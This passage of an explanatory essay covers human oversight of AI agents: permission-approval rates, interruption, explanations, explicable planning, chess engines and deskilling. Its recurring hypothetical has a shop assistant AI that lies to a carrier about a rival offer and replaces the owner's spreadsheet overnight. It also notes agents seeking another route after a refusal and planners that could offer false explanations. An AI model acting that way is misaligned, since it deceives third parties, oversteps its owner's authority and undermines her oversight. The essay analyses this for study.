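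### Why a 97 per cent approval rate is ambiguous

People may behave differently when the work is their own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's assistant for programmers, accepted 93 per cent of permission requests. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent.

A high approval rate could mean that users are inattentive or that nearly all the requests are fine. If 30 requests in every 1,000 are bad, a careful user who refuses exactly those 30 and a careless user who refuses 30 at random both approve 97 per cent, but the careless user stops only about one of the bad requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, says that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool shouldn't assume that they want the same decision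 next time.

To tell the two apart, researchers need to know which requests were bad. They could plant some, or ask independent reviewers to grade a sample of real ones, and then compare how often users refuse good requests and bad ones. They could also check whether users take longer over risky requests, whether users can say afterwards what they approved, and how often users undo it.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

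This is good evidence that people stop reading, but it probably exaggerates how careless they are with their own work, because the testers had no projects at stake and knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had a product decision to defend, since it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the check still missed 11 per cent.

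Claude Code users are much more critical of plans and reject 39 per cent of them, so they evidently don't approve everything out of habit. But a user may reject a plan because she has thought of something to add, and the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* edited many plans without getting better at spotting flawed ones.

Many users avoid approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave users too little information. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

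### Watching and interrupting

A user who gives up approval can still control the assistant by watching it and stopping it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

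Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the work. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that these users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The figures also don't measure how many errors users missed. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they disliked.

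Faults in code are harder to catch when the code passes its tests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with an assistant that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the tests provided. They fixed only 28 of 71 such faults, and when they missed one, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 per cent of the faults, while advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

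Seeing the assistant fail made people more careful, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but if the pattern holds, a few nights without problems would be enough to make the shop owner stop checking closely, and the owner would see no failure when the assistant lied to a carrier.

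Watching an agent work can distract users. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that operated websites for them. Supervision helped somewhat, but following the agent's written plan and its actions side by side made people less likely to notice manipulative features of the websites. They also felt less in control.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

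An assistant could explain each request, but in 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations could make people rely too much on AI, accepting its wrong answers along with its right ones. An explanation is usually an argument for the answer, so it can be persuasive even when the answer is wrong. In 2023, however, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce this overreliance. Hossain and colleagues conclude from both studies that explanations need to make checking easier. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly argued that an explanation is useful when it lets a person verify the answer.

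For instance, showing the shop owner the old and new routes on a map, with the miles for each, gives her something to check, whereas telling her that the optimiser "balances distance against traffic" does not.

Later experiments with language models have found both effects. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people earned a bonus for judging correctly whether an AI's answers were right. Seeing the AI's reasoning, or a summary of it, led them to believe more of its answers. The rate of false trust (belief in wrong answers) was 42 to 44 per cent. Each condition had only 25 people.

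*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had a more encouraging result with questions from the American law school admission test. People answered 72.5 per cent of the questions correctly when a language model explained its answer, against 48.5 per cent when they saw only an AI's answer. With explanations, people also recovered from the AI's mistakes more often, though still less than half the time. Explanations may have worked better here because readers can check an argument about a short passage against the passage itself.

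Users also have to check what they are shown. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that links to sources can reduce overreliance on AI search summaries, although few people inspect the sources. An assistant that has a real quote from a rival carrier should therefore put the price and date in its request for approval, not behind a link.

### Which steps to ask about

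Asking is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs. Let q be the chance that a step is one the user would refuse if she understood it, d the chance that she notices when asked, L the loss if the step goes ahead, and c the cost of asking. The assistant should ask when

q × d × L > c

Suppose a step has a 1 per cent chance of being bad (q), and a bad step would cost the shop owner $500 (L). Asking for her approval saves her $5 on average if she always notices a bad step. If she notices only 5 per cent of them, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, it saves her 25 cents, which may be less than her time is worth. Asking her to approve trivial steps can also make her less safe, because it encourages the habitual confirmation that OpenAI warns about.

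It therefore makes sense to ask the shop owner about the few steps that could do serious or lasting harm and that she can judge. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. At that rate, a night of 2,000 steps would include about 16 irreversible ones. The shop owner should see any email that makes a factual claim to a carrier, and any plan to replace her spreadsheet, but not the optimiser's calculations. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval requests could also show whether an action can be undone.

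Sixteen separate messages would still be a nuisance. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants wanted the assistant to group its questions into one interruption. If four emails mention the same rival offer, the shop owner need only answer one question about it. A button that approves all 16 actions at once would be much worse, because the owner could miss one bad action among 15 good ones. Hossain and colleagues varied what a request showed, not how many actions it covered, so this advice is more a sensible guess than a finding.

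The timing of approval requests matters too. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) preferred some checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end, and were happy with fewer checkpoints when the agent was accurate. The best time to ask about the carriers is before the first email, because by morning the other carriers may have replied to the same false claim.

Letting the user interrupt works better than asking for approval first when mistakes are easy to see and undo and the user is there to notice them. This is true of the new routes, since the owner can phone the driver at noon and go back to the old ones the next day. She can't take back an email sent while she is asleep, so the assistant should wait until she wakes up before sending one, and work on the routes in the meantime.

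She also needs to be able to say more than yes or no. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way to proceed when a user refuses permission. If she rejects the email without giving a reason, the assistant might phone the carrier and make the same claim. A reply such as "Don't claim offers we don't have" would rule out the phone call too.

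## What is lost when an assistant must choose a plan people can follow

Users would catch more mistakes if assistants chose plans that are easy to follow, but those plans may be slower or more expensive than the best one available. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how to choose sequences of actions, have tried to state this trade-off exactly. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) collects much of this research. It is mostly about robots, but the same methods apply to software.

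In their account, a planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each with its own conditions, effects and cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and its cost is the sum of theirs. The robot plans with its own description of the problem. A person watching has her own description, made up of her beliefs about the robot's abilities and goals. If the two descriptions differ, a good plan can look foolish to her.

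### Three ways to be easy to follow

Planning researchers distinguish three properties that are easy to confuse:

- An explicable plan is close to one the observer would expect, given what she knows.
- Goal-legible behaviour shows the observer early on which goal the robot is pursuing. Planning researchers often just call it legible, but she may still be unable to understand or check the method.
- Predictable behaviour leaves few ways to finish the task, so an observer who knows the goal can guess the remaining steps.

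The distinction between legible and predictable motion comes from *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013). Motion is legible if an observer can infer the goal from it, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. The paper's mathematical model implied that the two could conflict, and its experiments supported this. For example, Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* describes a robot arm that swings out further to the right than it needs to, so that people can tell sooner that it is reaching for the object on the right. Someone who already knew the target would have expected a more direct reach. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that too much exaggeration confused people and made them less confident about what the robot was doing.

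A small example shows the conflict in numbers. Suppose a robot in a storeroom can move only north or east, one square at a time. One shelf is two squares north of it, another is two squares east, and a third, where the robot is going, is in the far corner, two squares north and two east.

| First two moves | Shelves it could still be going to | Ways left to reach the far corner |
|---|---|---|
| East, east | East shelf or far corner | 1 |
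| East, north | Far corner only | 2 |

Going east twice is more predictable, because someone who knows the goal can work out the rest of the route. Going east and then north is more goal-legible, because it rules out the other two shelves as destinations. An observer who expects only that the robot will take a shortest route would find both explicable. But if the staff expect robots to go all the way along an aisle before turning, going east and then north is less explicable, even though it reveals the goal sooner.

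Behaviour can be predictable but inexplicable. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a robot avoids the straight path to its goal because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm may be able to predict the rest of the detour once it has begun, without knowing why the robot is making it.

The shop owner set her assistant's main goal, so she needs goal-legible behaviour mostly for the smaller goals it sets itself. For instance, when it opens her planning spreadsheet, it could be about to plan routes or replace the spreadsheet. Predictable behaviour would give her time to step in.

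### Putting a price on surprise

An explicable planner tries to keep down both the cost of its plan and the distance between that plan and what the person expects. Sreedharan and colleagues simplify the problem by adding the two together with weights. If α is the weight on distance, the planner chooses the plan with the lowest

cost + α × distance

Suppose the assistant has two plans for a two-day delivery round. Plan A takes 10 hours of driving and puts six stops where the owner wouldn't expect them. Plan B takes 13 hours and has only one such stop. If each unexpected stop counts as α hours of driving, plan A scores 10 + 6α and plan B scores 13 + α, so they tie at α = 0.6. Above 0.6, plan B has the lower score, and the assistant should choose it.

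Here α is the extra driving, in hours, that the owner would accept to have one fewer surprising stop, so an α of 0.6 means 36 minutes. The right value depends on what she cares about, so a planner can't find it by calculating more. She should normally set it herself, since she pays for the driving and deals with the confusion. A company could supply a default, provided she can see it and change it. She doesn't need algebra to set the value. If she would accept three more hours of driving to have one surprising stop rather than six, her α is above 0.6. The driver, who has to follow the round, might reasonably want a say as well.

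She may also want different values for different kinds of step. The optimiser can do its calculations in any order, however strange, but she might give up a good deal to avoid surprises in a contract.

A weakness of formulas like this is that a large enough saving can outweigh any surprise. If the invented offer saved enough money, the assistant would go ahead with it at any finite α. A rule against lying therefore has to be a fixed limit on which plans the assistant may consider.

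The result also depends on how the planner measures the distance between two plans. One measure that Sreedharan and colleagues describe divides the number of actions that appear in both plans by the number that appear in either, then subtracts the result from 1. It ignores order, so two rounds that visit the same 20 customers in different orders have a distance of zero. A single bad step also barely changes the distance in a long plan. If the owner expected 2,000 different actions and the assistant replaced one honest email with a false one, the distance would be 1 − 1,999/2,001, or about 0.001.

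Other measures compare the states that the two plans pass through, or how one action makes the next possible. A planner can also learn by asking people to rate whole plans, or by asking them what each action is for and counting the actions they cannot explain. The last method might catch the false email if the people labelling the actions could see that the offer was invented. Like Christiano's approval-directed agent, such a planner works only as well as it predicts what people think.

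Explicable plans can also take longer to find. A planner can't determine how explicable a plan is until the plan is complete, because even the last step of a sensible plan can be odd. For example, a self-driving car might turn left, park and only then switch on its left indicator. The planner may therefore have to keep searching after it finds a plan that works.

### Correcting the user's picture instead

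With plan B, the owner pays for three more hours of driving because of what she happens to believe. The assistant could instead keep plan A and correct her beliefs, which planning researchers call model reconciliation. It works roughly like this:

1. The assistant compares its own description of the task with its estimate of the user's.
2. It looks for differences that make its plan seem worse to her than it is.
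3. It tells her the smallest set of facts that would make the plan sensible from her point of view.

Suppose the assistant sends the van six miles round by the motorway when the owner expects it to cross the old bridge. The assistant knows three things she doesn't: the bridge now has a height limit that the van exceeds, fuel costs slightly more than last week, and one customer has a new phone number. It only needs to tell her about the height limit, because knowing that, she would choose the motorway herself.

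Explaining a plan also takes effort. Suppose that explaining plan A is as much trouble to her as an hour of driving, and leaves only one stop that still surprises her. The explained plan then scores 11 + α, which beats plan B whatever α is, and beats the unexplained plan A once α is above 0.2. Sreedharan and colleagues call it balanced planning when a robot weighs explaining a plan against changing it. The case for explaining is stronger if the round repeats, since she needs to hear about the bridge only once but would have to do plan B's extra driving every time.

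Sometimes it is easier to change the surroundings. In another example, a restaurant robot can't fit between two tables, though customers expect it to take that route. The owners could put up barriers so that customers expect it to go the longer way round. The barriers are a one-off expense that may be worthwhile if the robot makes the same trip all day.

Model reconciliation works best when the user lacks a fact. It usually assumes that she can work out which plan is best once she has the right facts. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that most research on interpretable behaviour treats people as perfectly rational in this way. Model reconciliation would not help the shop owner follow the route optimiser, even if she knew every address, road closure and fuel price.

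The same technique can produce lies. An assistant that can work out which true statement would make its plan acceptable can do the same with false ones, and "the bridge is closed" might satisfy the owner just as well as the truth. Sreedharan and colleagues warn against training a system to give whatever explanations users find satisfying, because misleading ones can satisfy them. They want explanations to be sound, meaning that the decision would change if the stated reason turned out false. If the council removed the height limit, the assistant should send the van back over the bridge. The owner should also be able to correct the assistant, since she may know that the limit applies only to lorries.

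### Strong engines with weaker partners

The planning formula shows how to weigh what is lost by choosing an easier plan, but not how large that loss usually is. Chess offers some evidence, because chess programs, or engines, play far better than people and every game has a clear result.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chess engine designed to suit a weaker partner does better in a team than a stronger engine. The strong engine was Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, run at a superhuman level. The weaker partner was a version of Maia, an engine that imitates human players, trained on games by roughly the bottom fifth of players on the website Lichess.

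Each team had a strong senior and a weak junior, and the teams played two kinds of game. In the tag-team game, a coin toss before every move decided which partner made it, and the partners could not consult each other. In "hand and brain", the senior named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior chose a move for a piece of that type.

The researchers built three kinds of senior. Tree searched ahead using Maia's evaluations of moves and positions, so it explored the kinds of move its partner might make. Expector simulated the other players' likely next moves and chose the move with the best average result. Attuned was a copy of Leela trained further on 10,000 games played by teams of Leela and Maia.

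The table gives each engine's share of the points against Leela, counting a draw as half a win. In the team games, both sides had Maia as the junior. The last column is for the tag-team versions of the engines.

| Senior | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

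Playing alone, Tree lost almost every game to Leela, but it beat Leela in both types of team game. Neither weakness nor similarity to the junior explains Tree's success, because a second Maia did very badly as the senior. In the tag-team games, Expector's own moves lost an average of 0.21 percentage points more in winning chances per move than Leela's. But Expector's junior lost 0.84 points less per move than Leela's junior, which more than made up for it.

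Much of the advantage came from setting traps for the other team's junior, so this is not proof that clearer play wins. A version of Expector that tried only to help its partner scored 57 per cent, while one that tried only to trick the opponent scored 62.5 per cent. In hand and brain, Tree's choices made its partner's moves slightly worse. The help-only result is the best evidence here that playing to suit a partner improves results, and its margin is modest.

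The engines also had to suit a particular partner. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a weakened version of the engine Stockfish that was about as strong but played very differently, Expector and Attuned each scored only 44 per cent. Expector did better with imitations of 23 individual human players, scoring a median of 53.3 per cent. No people played in any of these games. Maia can copy a weak player's mistakes, but it can't ask its partner a question or learn from that partner.

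The study shows that the strongest method isn't always best when someone less capable may have to take over. When the assistant replaced the shop owner's spreadsheet, she was the one who might have to take over.

### Teaching grandmasters a machine's ideas

An assistant might not have to give up its unusual methods if people could learn them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn chess concepts from AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

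AlphaZero's ideas are not written down anywhere, so the researchers had to extract them from the network's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each position. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and searched for a simple pattern in the numbers that was stronger throughout the preferred line than in the rejected one. They treated each such pattern as a possible concept.

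Next they tested whether each concept could be taught. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether that version chose better moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because the patterns didn't consistently fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

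| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, that weakness made it worthwhile to give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. A strong player can follow this plan once someone points it out, but hardly anyone would have thought of it.

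Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Four grandmasters is a very small sample, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which shows that a player can apply an idea but not that they can explain it. The researchers themselves found it hard to say exactly what the positions for one concept had in common.

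Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people can't understand a method just because nobody understands it yet. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many of AlphaZero's internal patterns correspond to human chess concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. The earlier grandmaster study can't show how much of what is unfamiliar in these engines people could learn, because its filters had already removed most of the candidate concepts.

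### How far chess is a guide

Chess is unusually well suited to teaching people a machine's methods. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and a player who doubts an idea can try it again from the same position. The shop owner can't rerun last week's negotiation with a carrier to see what an honest request would have achieved. The grandmasters had also spent most of their lives on chess, while she has a few minutes before opening time and doesn't want to become an expert on routes.

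The chess comparison also leaves out most of the ethical problem. Traps are fair in chess, so an engine can fairly win by relying on its opponents' mistakes. The assistant also gained when the carriers mistakenly believed there was a rival offer, but the carriers had never agreed to rules that allowed this.

Chess may also exaggerate what people lose by insisting on a plan they can follow. In one position that Schut and colleagues describe, only AlphaZero's counterintuitive plan kept the advantage. Everyday tasks often have several nearly equally good plans, and the most familiar may be only slightly worse than the best. The owner can measure the difference by asking her assistant to plan last month's deliveries with and without the requirement that she can follow the plan, then comparing the mileage.

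## Whether relying on methods one cannot follow weakens skill and agency

The shop owner could compare the mileage to see how much extra driving an easier plan would require this month, but she couldn't learn from that how she would be affected if the assistant planned every delivery for the next three years. She might forget how to plan a round or lose some of her say in how the shop runs.

Losing a skill is different from losing agency. A skill is the ability to do a particular thing oneself, such as planning a route or finding a fault in a program. Agency is the ability to set goals, choose among means and change course. A company director may still have plenty of agency without being able to type, and even an expert driver has rather little if they have to obey a satnav.

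A person who relies on an assistant may lose a skill because she doesn't understand what the assistant did, in which case an explanation should help. She may also lose it because she has stopped practising, and she could then get worse even if she understood every step.

### A wish granted and an option lost

Alex John London, who defends accurate diagnostic programs that nobody can explain, has also tried to define what it takes for an AI system to assist someone. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, start from the capability approach, a theory associated with Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum that judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. They write what a person achieves as

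b = f(x; s, c)

where x is her resources, s is the conditions of her society, c is her own characteristics, including her skills, and f is the way she puts them to use. Her freedom is the set of every b that she could reach by choosing differently.

London and Heidari separate a person's passing preferences from the values she would hold on reflection. An assistant that serves only her passing preferences gives her a weak benefit. It also does wrong if it takes away one of her best options by her considered values and leaves nothing as good. For each of those options b, there must afterwards be some option b′ with

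v(b′) ≥ v(b)

Here v scores an option separately on each thing she cares about, and b′ must do at least as well on all of them.

Suppose the shop owner cares about saving time and about being able to run the shop without outside help. Her old spreadsheet scores 5 out of 10 for time and 8 for independence. (These scores are invented.)

| What the assistant does | Her options afterwards (time, independence) | Is one at least as good as before? | Is one better in some way and worse in none? |
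|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the spreadsheet with code | (7, 3) | No | No |
| Adds the code and keeps the spreadsheet | (5, 8) or (7, 3) | Yes | No |
| Improves the spreadsheet | (6, 8) | Yes | Yes |

She may be delighted with the code that morning because it saves her time, but it still fails the test because she no longer has an option that scores 8 for independence. The test, shown in the last column, is London and Heidari's formal condition for assistance that advances a person's life plans. It seems too strict about the middle row, where she has gained a choice and lost nothing. Their own verbal summary of the condition would allow that case.

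The answer depends on what the shop owner values. If she doesn't mind calling a programmer, replacing the spreadsheet is clearly an improvement. As long as she keeps her subscription, she can ask for changes to her planning tool that she could never have made herself. London and Heidari cite a similar case as an example of meaningful benefit, in which a small firm's owner can adapt business software through plain-language requests. But London and Heidari also point out that relying on a system for something important makes a person vulnerable to its faults.

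Their model describes a single moment and treats her skills as fixed, although they note that people build skills through repeated practice. It can therefore represent the loss of a spreadsheet overnight, but not the gradual loss of the ability to plan a round.

### Programmers who leave the code to AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when an AI helps them. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

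The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

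| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
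| Had it find and fix their errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The two people in the top row did no more of the coding than those who handed over everything, yet they scored more than twice as high. People who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as people who pasted it. This suggests that thinking about the code matters more than producing it, and that explanations can help people who ask for them. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the top scorers may have done better because they were more curious.

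Explanations probably can't replace all of the practice. The typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors, compared with one for those with it, and Shen and Tamkin think solving those errors taught people a good deal. All the participants used Python regularly, so most could probably have followed the assistant's code if they had tried, but legible code doesn't teach much to someone who has no reason to read it. Some later said they had been lazy or wished they had read the code more closely.

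The experiment lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant, so it can't show what happens over a year of working with agents. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared chatbots with coding agents, which change the code themselves. People with agents did better on the first task but understood their code much less well (d > 0.80). When they had to extend the code, they did no better than people with chatbots. According to the paper, agents gave them better code to start from, but they found it harder to use because they understood it less. They still preferred the agents.

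This is close to the shop owner's situation, except that she can't program at all. The study also found that people understood more when the agent wrote simpler code. Simpler code would help her nephew and make a hired programmer's job cheaper, but she still couldn't edit it herself.

### Getting worse at something one understands

Fractions are a useful test because most adults have learned the method. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems.

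In the larger fraction experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, those who had been given the assistant solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked alone, a small difference (d = 0.20). An earlier experiment found a larger difference, 57 per cent compared with 74 per cent, but its exclusion rules may have kept more weak solvers in the AI group.

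In the larger experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, about the same as people who had worked alone. All the groups had done about equally well on a pretest. But people chose how to use the assistant, as in Shen and Tamkin's study, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference.

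The people in this experiment could have followed the AI's method, but they had stopped doing the sums themselves. An explanation of how the AI reached 7/12 would have helped only if they had worked through it. Some of the skipping may also have come from annoyance at losing the assistant, since people were paid the same however they did. And a session of about 15 minutes shows that people quickly start making less effort, not that they lose a skill for good.

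Studies of doctors come closer to long-term use. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could turn into cancer, and AI software can now mark possible ones on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent in colonoscopies they did without AI. After adjusting for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower. But the study was not randomised, and differences in the patients or the season might explain some of the fall.

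A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
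| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the trial's margin of error runs from 24 per cent lower odds to 12 per cent higher, which excludes a fall as large as the Polish one. The comparison is rough, because the trials counted different growths and the Polish clinics were still using AI when their doctors' unaided results fell. Switching between working with and without AI might itself make doctors less attentive.

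In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the software was pointing them out, but almost none of the improvement lasted once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. The doctors could see each polyp for themselves, but being shown polyps hundreds of times did not make them noticeably better at finding them unaided. If the Polish doctors did get worse, it was probably because they searched less carefully, and explaining how the software recognises a polyp wouldn't have changed that.

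### Handing over the decision

People can also lose agency while keeping all their skills. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to flag conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

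Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software.

Some users asked Claude what to say to a partner, sent its words unchanged and regretted it at once. Some wrote, "It wasn't me". They could understand every word, and most could presumably have written their own messages. The harm came from letting Claude decide what to say. If Claude had explained why it chose those words, users might even have been more willing to send them. If it had asked a question such as "What do you want her to know?", it would have left the decision with the user.

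Users rated the conversations with moderate or severe risk positively more often than conversations in general. But ratings fell well below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values. A company that judges its assistant by immediate ratings could therefore miss the problem, much as approval rates can hide inattention.

The study has limits that matter for the shop owner. Sharma and colleagues saw one conversation at a time, so they usually couldn't tell what a user did next. They also excluded purely technical uses, and counted the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needed that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. The low rate for software therefore doesn't show that programmers are keeping their skills.

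*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 25 models behave when a user's agency is at stake. Each model received 500 simulated messages for each of six behaviours, and another model marked the replies.

| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% | GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus all above 60%; 12 older models below 10% |
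| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value the user has stated | 42.1% | Meta's models 56.2%; Anthropic's 25.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement in the message | 39.6% | xAI's models 50.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life choice to the user | 39.2% | Anthropic's models 59.5%; xAI's 17.8% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a learner without giving the answer | 33.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus 62.0%; GPT-5 42.9% |
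| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become a partner or personal adviser | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku 93.5%; Claude 4 Sonnet 12.7% |

Anthropic's models had the best overall record but were the worst at respecting unusual values. Newer models were not always better, and Claude 4 did worse than Claude 3.5 on social boundaries.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank models. Some of the marking is also debatable. For example, an experienced user may prefer a sensible guess to a clarifying question. When 468 people marked a sample of the replies, they often disagreed with each other, and the marking model was closer to their average mark than individual people were. The scores also describe models from 2025 and earlier, each answering a single message.

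The learning test is less relevant to the shop owner than it sounds, because its simulated users ask not to be given the answer and she never asked for that. The test about clarifying questions is closer to her case, but none of the tests involve an assistant that changes a user's tools while the user is asleep.

### Skills people are right to give up

People give up skills all the time and are often glad to. Sharma and colleagues mention a navigator who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS. The shop owner may find route planning tedious and prefer to spend the time with customers. Anthropic's test for healthy reliance is whether she would endorse that choice on reflection. If she would, she has no reason to keep practising.

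This is a good reply unless she later needs the skill to supervise the assistant, repair its work or replace it. A navigator who relies on GPS, for example, will need to know how to steer by the stars if the GPS fails at sea. Shen and Tamkin make a similar point about programmers, who increasingly have to check code written by AI. Much of that job is finding faults, the ability that suffered most in their experiment. Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers fixed far more hidden faults than beginners did. A company that lets AI do all its beginners' work may therefore later have few people able to check the AI.

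Someone other than the user can do the checking. A patient doesn't have to know how to find a polyp, as long as some doctor does. Likewise, when something breaks, the shop owner can hire a programmer, which takes time and money but leaves her in control. She is in more trouble if the code fails at 6 a.m. with 20 parcels waiting, or if the assistant's maker doubles the price and she has no other way to plan her deliveries.

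She could get through such a morning without being as good as the optimiser. Grouping the orders by neighbourhood would get the parcels delivered, though it would use some extra fuel. She could keep that much skill by planning one round every month or so without the assistant, which would also show her whether she still can.

Her spreadsheet needs a different remedy, because she never had the skill to maintain code. A line-by-line explanation of the 200 lines would take up her evening and leave her unable to change them. The assistant could instead have written the code to read the fuel surcharge from a cell in her old spreadsheet. She would then update that cell when a carrier changed its surcharge, as she always had, without having to follow the code. This works only for changes somebody foresaw. If a carrier started charging by volume instead of weight, she would need the assistant or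 a programmer again, unless she had kept a working copy of the old spreadsheet.

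## Who deserves credit and who answers for the work

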